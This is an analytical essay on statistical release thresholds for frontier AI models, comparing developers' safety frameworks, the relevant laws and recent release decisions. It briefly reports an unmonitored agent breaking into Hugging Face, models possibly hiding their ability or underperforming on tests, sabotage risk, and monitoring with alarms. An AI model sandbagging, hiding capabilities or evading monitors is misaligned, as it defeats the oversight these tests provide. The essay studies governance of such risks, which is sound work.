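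*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. A company that tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Companies have many bad candidates they could test, since by one estimate they abandon 30,000 for every drug that reaches late-stage trials.

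They also calculated the average profit from testing a known placebo under three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming $50 million in trial costs.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
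| Two trials, either significant | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

On the same assumptions, requiring one trial at the usual 2.5% would make a placebo worth testing if approval was worth more than $2 billion. A lower standard could therefore change what companies test, which is a problem for part of Prasad and Makary's case. They accept that two trials are valuable when companies test inert substances, but say that modern companies rarely do. They also expect a surge in drug development, and the requirement for confirmatory evidence would have to keep the bad candidates out. Bates and colleagues similarly object that the decision analysis by Isakov and colleagues leaves out incentives. With a 27.9% false-approval rate, a $50 million trial of a placebo pays off if approval is worth more than $179 million.

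The numbers change if ineffective drugs earn less. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) considers a case where trials cost $200 million and an ineffective drug earns at most $800 million in profit on average. In that case, even the loosest standard in the table would deter a company that knew its drug was useless. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers that refuse to pay.

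Companies rarely know for certain whether a drug works. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show that the regulator can still learn something from a company's willingness to pay for a trial. A company that expects at least to break even must believe its chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that the drug is both ineffective and approved is at most the test's false-approval rate, τ. Dividing one by the other gives

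share of approved drugs that are ineffective ≤ τR/C.

The regulator needs no prior of its own. The result holds if companies' beliefs are accurate, and a version holds without any beliefs as long as companies as a group are not losing money. Bates and colleagues suggest setting τ at about C/(4R), which keeps the share below 25%. They consider that acceptable for drugs because rejecting good ones does so much harm. A release decision with a high L would need a much lower share.

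A strict standard can also discourage good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose the size of their trials, and it also counts effective drugs that never enter a trial as mistakes. These are most likely to be drugs with small markets. In the model, a company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment runs the smallest trial the regulator allows, because chance affects the result most in a small trial. A rule for AI models should therefore set a minimum test size as well as an error rate.

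### A cheap test and a lucrative release

AI tests can cost very little compared with what a release is worth. Suppose an automated cyber test costs $100,000, and releasing a model without the required safeguards would earn $200 million more than releasing it with them. A developer that knows its model is dangerous would still profit on average from taking the test if the false-release rate were above $100,000/$200 million, or 0.05%. At a 5% rate, it would gain $9.9 million on average. The cost of training the model doesn't count because the developer has already paid it.

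If a dangerous model succeeds on 10% of independent trials, 73 clean trials are enough to bring the rate below 0.05%. But if there is a 1% chance that a shared problem makes every trial come out clean, the gamble is worth about $2 million however many trials the developer runs. Better statistics can't fix that, so the incentives would have to change:

- A $2 million fee for each attempt would make the gamble unprofitable, at a cost to an honest developer of 1% of what is at stake.
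- An expected penalty of $190 million for a false release would also be enough. If regulators caught half of all false releases, the fine would have to be $380 million.
- Cheaper safeguards reduce the temptation. If they cost the developer only $2 million in lost profit, even a 5% false-release rate would deter it.

The bound on the share of bad approvals is less useful here. With a 5% false-release rate, the formula gives an upper limit of 10,000%, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%. A developer's decision to test is also less informative, because drug companies pay for trials of only a few promising candidates, whereas leading AI developers routinely test their most capable models.

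Rewards can also grow with the evidence, which fits staged release. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies companies that can stop collecting data whenever they like. It shows that a regulator deters bad products under every stopping plan if the reward, divided by the cost of entry, is an e-process, like the bettor's money in the earlier example. In one scheme, the regulator pays a reward r each time the evidence first reaches a new level a. An ineffective product reaches that level with probability at most 1/a, so its expected reward for that level is at most r/a. The sum of these r/a bounds over all levels must not exceed the entry cost.

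If entry costs $2 million, for example, a regulator could allow access for selected users, worth $20 million to the developer, once the bettor's money had grown 20-fold. A general release worth another $200 million would require 200-fold growth. Each step uses $1 million of the allowance, so a developer with a dangerous model can't expect a profit, no matter when it stops. The scheme assumes that a dangerous model can't pass the test by hiding its ability.

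### Where the comparison fails

People who take a drug accept its risks in return for a possible benefit to themselves, so patients' preferences can set the cost ratio for a heart device. But the victims of an attack that an AI model made possible may never have used the model. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem with opioids, which also kill people who never had a prescription. They can count those deaths when weighing benefits against risks. A developer can likewise count harm to outsiders when it sets L, but it can't rely on its users to say how much of that harm is acceptable.

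Harms from drugs and AI releases also differ in timing. If a million people take a drug that kills one in 10,000, about 100 die, and the first deaths can prompt a warning. If an AI release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is also 100, so the expected-cost rule treats the two alike. But the AI release will usually cause no deaths, and any it does cause may come all at once. Surveillance after release can therefore replace much less of the testing before release than it can for drugs. Blocked requests and failed attacks can still provide some warning if the developer looks for them and reports them.

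Unlike a drug's side effects, attackers adapt. They look for the cases that testers missed, so an average over typical users can badly understate what attackers could achieve. Drug regulators also consider deliberate misuse. Before a company can describe an opioid as abuse-deterrent, the FDA expects laboratories to try crushing and dissolving the pills, and may ask for studies with recreational drug users. These tests resemble expert attempts to misuse an AI model and have the same weakness, because someone may later find a method that the testers didn't try.

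An approved drug can stay the same for decades, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. AI developers replace their models within months, faster than a trial like Hong and colleagues' can finish. Some medical products change quickly too. Manufacturers update flu vaccines every year without repeating large trials of whether they prevent illness, and the FDA can authorise planned changes to AI-based medical devices in advance. Both practices assume that the new version is similar to the old one in the ways that matter, which is a weak assumption for a model built to be more capable.

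Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products. They pay for the trials and usually run them, but the FDA can review the plan beforehand, obtain data on individual participants and inspect the trial sites. AI developers mostly choose what outsiders see. Independent testing helps, but an outside tester with a few weeks and limited access to a model learns much less about it than an FDA reviewer knows about a drug. A legal right to inspect test records would narrow this gap without requiring a government to run the tests itself.

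The largest difference is that no agency comparable to a drug regulator has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, which could be an advantage in some circumstances. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares arrangements in which either the researcher or a separate evaluator controls the decision. It finds that leaving the decision with the researcher can be best for society when information is costly enough to collect. This supports developers' discretion more for year-long laboratory trials than for automated tests that cost little to repeat.

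Tetenov's argument also requires a regulator that commits to its standard before anyone runs a test. A developer that approves its own releases collects the profit and decides what counts as passing. If it publishes its rule in advance, a later change is easier to notice, and customers, insurers and courts may punish the developer for it. But none of them can refuse approval, and the developer can still rewrite the rule after a bad result.

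## What do developers' written thresholds require, and how do they compare?

For now, developers mostly write the rules that govern the release of their own AI models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was also found to be an unreleased OpenAI model, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had not been monitoring it. OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 text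 before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it gave Astra that rating under the existing framework on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. The company was still working on a framework for its newer practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

The table compares these two policies with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Those three companies may have revised their frameworks since then. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026.

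| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the threshold measure? | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of research, opportunity for sabotage | Ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI research | Ability in weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research and undermining human control | Whether the model enables a particular cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe | How often the model answers forbidden requests or lies |
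| Does it have a number? | For AI research only | For AI research only | No | No | Yes: 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 |
| Who must prove what? | The company explains why benefits justify the risks | Tests must point to danger; safeguards must then prove adequate | Tests must raise an alert; a safety case must then justify release | Assessors must find that the model helps with a scenario | The company must measure rates below the limits |
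| How does it treat uncertainty? | In words | Test results count as a lower bound on ability | Alerts come before the threshold | Expert judgment | No stated margin |
| How does it combine tests? | Overall judgment | Automated tests, deeper studies if needed, then judgment | Early-warning tests, then judgment | Judgment on each scenario | A separate limit for each risk |
| How often? | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much stronger models | Before each covered release | Regularly, with no fixed interval | During development and before release | Before release |
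| What does crossing trigger? | Planned safeguards and reporting, sometimes outside review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | A safety case and stronger security | High: no release. Critical: stop development | More safeguards before release |
| Who decides? | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies | Senior leadership | The company, with an owner for each risk |
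| Can the company relax it? | Yes, the stricter industry standard does not bind it | Yes, if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Yes, some measures depend on what other developers do | The comparison with existing tools is built in | Trusted users may get wider access |

None of the five gives a false-release rate, a cost ratio or an error budget for a series of models.

xAI's limits are the easiest to check. Showing that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests takes only 59 independent clean prompts at the usual 95% confidence. But a model just inside that limit would give someone who tried 20 independent requests a 64% chance of at least one answer. The limits also measure how a model behaves, not what it can do, so a model far above any capability threshold could meet them.

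### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of such harm through a new kind of route, with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, along with security controls during development. Critical models also need adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

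This definition sets the size of the harm but not its probability, so it doesn't determine L. Suppose a false release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $300 billion of damage, and a false pause costs $100 million. The expected harm is then $300 million and L is only 3, so the developer could release the model even with a 25% chance that it is above the threshold. For L to reach 100 from economic damage alone, the chance of an attack would have to be about 1 in 30. A developer that considers a false release 100 times as bad as a false pause must expect larger disasters, consider an attack fairly likely, or give deaths much more weight than money.

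OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes sense for writing a test, but it can leave serious dangers outside the rule. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list in 2025, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Deliberate underperformance in tests is on the same list. Under the expected-cost rule, a danger that nobody can measure keeps its prior probability, and the developer still has to decide whether that is low enough to release the model.

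### The same danger in different words

Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. A model that helped a novice make a weapon but not use it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that help actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale, so applying it requires an estimate of harm as well as ability.

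OpenAI measures the help a model gives against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a model can't look harmless merely because earlier models gave similar help. Meta's Critical level applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That baseline can rise whenever another company releases a capable model, so a model that meets the threshold one year could fall below it the next.

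Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher biological thresholds are more alike than the responses they trigger. Anthropic's covers a model that a well-funded team could use instead of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need to make a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. At that level, OpenAI's text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers.

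Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyber, although cyber ability could contribute to the sabotage it does cover. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it automates either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems or devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal. A developer that wants to rule out Critical therefore has to show that the model lacks both abilities. As with testing several domains, each extra ability to rule out adds to the chance of a false pause.

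AI research is the only domain with numerical capability thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic compares that rate with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models.

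The second comparison can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose effective compute once grew ninefold a year, but chips and money have become so scarce that it would now grow only threefold without AI systems doing research. If AI brought growth back to ninefold, it would have doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases. The threshold would still not be met, because growth would also have to be twice as fast as the old ninefold pace. Anthropic made this requirement explicit in July 2026, reasoning that a steady pace is no evidence of a runaway acceleration. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

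OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires either a superhuman research agent or a model that, for several months, makes a generation's worth of progress five times as fast as in 2024. The second condition could be met very late, because three months at that speed would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold requires a smaller acceleration and also counts expected progress, which makes it closer to a warning level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's November filing, in which the company relied on expected progress, rather than observations of current models, to determine that it had met the threshold.

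### Where the burden of proof falls

Under OpenAI's framework, a covered model first takes automated tests, each with an indicative score the company chose in advance. This stage works much like a presumption of safety, because if the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the panel needs more evidence, it can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

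For a model at or above High, the presumption reverses, and the panel recommends release only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework is most exposed to a false release at the first stage, because nobody has to show that the safeguards can contain a capability the tests miss.

OpenAI tries to reduce that danger by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, and by treating the results as a lower bound. If a model may be hiding its ability, the framework suggests using a conservative upper bound instead, but doesn't specify how to calculate one or how confident the panel should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 structure more sensible than the old one, but argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguard sections generally leave out the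 level of assurance. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the panel.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses uncertainty in words rather than numbers. It argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout that the company doesn't know about, and that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, and another takes them to mean 5% and 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.25% for the first reader and 2% for the second. With L = 100, the highest acceptable chance is about 1%, so only the first reader would release the model.

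### Anthropic's change from a pause to a "strong argument"

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was mainly a promise about its own conduct. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

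In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change gave the company more discretion, but it still had to show that a model was below the threshold.

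Ruling out a threshold became harder as models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously at the basic weapons threshold but does not guarantee it. The gap between plan and recommendation is much wider at the AI research threshold, where the recommendations call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states, and insiders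 up to the company's own CEO, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans measures such as security research, logging all critical AI development activities and publishing the results, but it does not promise to reach that level of safety.

Anthropic's policy no longer automatically requires a pause when protection is inadequate. Instead, the company must publish risk reports explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the company concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold and its public report leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must read the fuller version and publish comments, but the reviewer can't block a release.

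Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It also found that lists of required controls for future models were too rigid.

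In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The objection is serious because a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and a commitment the company can withdraw at that point gives little assurance. Anthropic's best reply is that keeping a promise in the policy that it no longer intended to honor would have been worse. That justifies announcing the change, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have made it.

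The term "strong argument" also doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is acceptable or how sure a developer must be that the true increase is smaller. At the basic weapons threshold, for example, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer would need to set both numbers, as a company does in a non-inferiority trial. One developer might require 80% confidence that the extra annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, and another 99% confidence that it is below 1 in a million. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

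Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it says it would strongly consider doing so to improve safety. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its CEO considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says that developers need to slow down and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.

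OpenAI is also moving towards written arguments. In September 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would bring the decision forward from release to training, which matters for models that can cause harm inside the company. OpenAI treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

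### What the competitor clauses do to the cost ratio

Both companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own precautions. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

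Anthropic's clauses mostly concern models past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but doesn't necessarily require a delay.

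The clauses differ in what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals have done. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it would need. However, OpenAI's panel considers the risk from other companies' models in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can influence the outcome even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

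In the expected-cost rule, a rival's release lowers L if some of the harm would happen anyway. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, so either both models are above the threshold or neither is. If they are above it, the first release without safeguards causes 80 units of harm and the second adds 20. Each company loses one unit if it holds back a safe model. A company's L is 80 if it acts alone and 20 after its rival releases, which raises the highest acceptable probability of danger from 1.2% to 4.8%.

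If that probability is 3% and the rival has released, the expected cost of following is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 units, compared with 0.97 for holding back, so the second company releases too. Together they cause an expected 3 units of harm, whereas the expected cost would have been 1.94 if both had held back. Following can therefore be right given what the other company has done, even though both companies and the public would be better off if neither had released.

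Anthropic's second clause addresses this problem by committing the company to restraint when its competitors are restrained. But the commitment requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive competitor can prevent the clause from applying. The first clause has a built-in time limit. If Anthropic's lead is six months, it can abandon the delay after six months even if the probability of danger hasn't changed.

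OpenAI's condition about overall risk would probably block the second release in this example, because adding 20 units of harm to 80 is an increase of a quarter. Its requirement to keep better safeguards than the rival is less strict. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and still meet that requirement.

Both companies attach some accountability to these arguments. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. That would help outsiders notice if many small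 contributions were adding up.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

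Almost all the frameworks lacked a quantitative limit on acceptable risk, clear capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. The first two gaps matter most for a release rule, because without a risk limit and capability thresholds, a reader can't work out which test results would stop a release.

The scores rate what companies wrote, and companies may act more or less cautiously than their frameworks require. The scores also depend on the choice and weighting of the criteria. Anthropic's 2025 score does not apply to its current policy, because Anthropic rewrote the policy after the assessment came out, adding regular risk reports and more outside review but removing the commitment to pause.

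### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Developers that follow that chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may proceed only if the resulting risk is acceptable, and they must explain why it is and leave a safety margin. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year.

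Because the code requires developers to define a tier that has not yet been reached, they must plan a step ahead. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to do this in March 2025. It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, but came to consider the approach unnecessarily complex. The code still lets each developer choose the tiers and the size of the margin, so two companies could both comply and have very different false-release rates.

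California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. It must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them before deployment or extensive internal use. The law doesn't prescribe the thresholds. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

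SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, far below the level OpenAI calls severe harm. The EU code also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. The new framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate documents.

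Making published frameworks enforceable gives developers a reason to write them vaguely. A company that promises to pause at a particular score can break the law by releasing a model that reaches it, while a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised to exercise judgment. The penalties are also small compared with what a release can be worth. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, where skipping safeguards was worth $200 million, deterring a developer from gambling on a weak test took an expected penalty of $190 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $6.3 billion in turnover, the expected penalty would reach $190 million only if the company was certain to be caught and fined the maximum.

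## What have developers decided when the results were unclear?

The table lists the main public decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made about hard cases between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Model | Developer's conclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the biological threshold | Release with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High biological ability | Release with the High safeguards anyway |
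| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold, with growing doubt | Release, plus a report on sabotage risk |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Above one biological threshold, below the next | Protections against both dangers |
| August–September 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber ability possible, then confirmed | Delay, then release with safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short in alignment tests | Shelved |
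| November 2026 | Anthropic's future models | AI research threshold met on expected progress | Measures planned in its policy |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's new frontier models | Misuse filters need to improve | Pause on general release |

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model as well. According to the Opus 4 system card, the average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was 2.5 times the internet-only score, but both scores had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.

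Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model was above its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it said that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. Although it had not concluded that Opus 4 was above the threshold, it released the model with the safeguards the threshold required, including filters for dangerous biological requests and tighter security for the model's weights, while Sonnet 4 got only the standard ones. Anthropic thus put the burden of proof on showing that Opus 4 was safe. It thought the evidence was good enough to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold up.

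OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its standard for a High rating, but it treated the system as High anyway. OpenAI later said that in June it had seen its models approaching that threshold and had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more outside testing. That preparation made it easier to treat a doubtful case as dangerous without a long delay.

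When a developer can't rule out a danger, safeguards can be justified at a much lower probability of danger than a pause. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs 100 units and pausing a safe one costs one. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm cost 0.05 units in lost revenue and blocked legitimate requests. The developer should add the safeguards if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than about 0.06%, but should hold the model back only if that chance is more than 8.6%.

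The calculation depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the developer should hold the model back at 1.9%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological filters that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A developer can therefore assign the burden of proof correctly and still make a false release, if the model is above the threshold and the required safeguards are not fully working.

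### The threshold that Opus 4.6 did not cross

In February 2026, Anthropic judged, despite doubts, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold. The threshold then covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

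Sixteen independent trials without a success would leave a 95% upper bound of 17% on the success rate. Sixteen colleagues provide less evidence than that, because they use the same model for similar work and discuss it with one another. They also work for the company that would face new requirements if they answered yes. But people who work with a model every day are well placed to notice what it can't do, which a saturated test doesn't reveal.

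Anthropic didn't want to rely on such assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a similar document, an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. So Anthropic did some of what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. It also used a different standard of proof than it had for Opus 4. It had applied stronger safeguards to that model because it couldn't rule out the biology threshold, but it didn't treat growing difficulty in ruling out the AI research threshold as enough to count that threshold as crossed.

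METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments twice that spring. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. METR's confidence rested partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in use without a major incident. Developers don't have that evidence before release, and a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence anyway. If incidents occur at random, eight weeks without one are consistent with a rate of nearly 20 a year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it.

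### Two biological findings for one model

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for help with new ones. The company added protections against both.

The higher threshold is hard to test because no responsible developer would check whether a model can create and deploy a new biological weapon from start to finish. Developers instead test parts of the work, such as planning or troubleshooting. They would need convincing evidence on every essential part to show that the model is above the threshold, but one apparent weakness is enough to conclude that it is below. As with the three skills behind severe cyber incidents, each extra part increases the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model.

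Adding the protections anyway reduces the damage if Anthropic's finding is wrong. But a developer that adds protections its threshold did not require can also remove them without first showing that the model is safe.

In a public reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company has very strong biological safeguards because it has seen concerning results in trials with people. He adds that it has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He also lists delaying Mythos among the company's commercially costly decisions. No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, so its written rule was only part of the reason for its caution.

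### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

The company was also responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to both. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring in general added roughly 20%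 to the computing needed for the work it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. OpenAI therefore presumed danger when an alarm was unresolved, as it had with the model itself.

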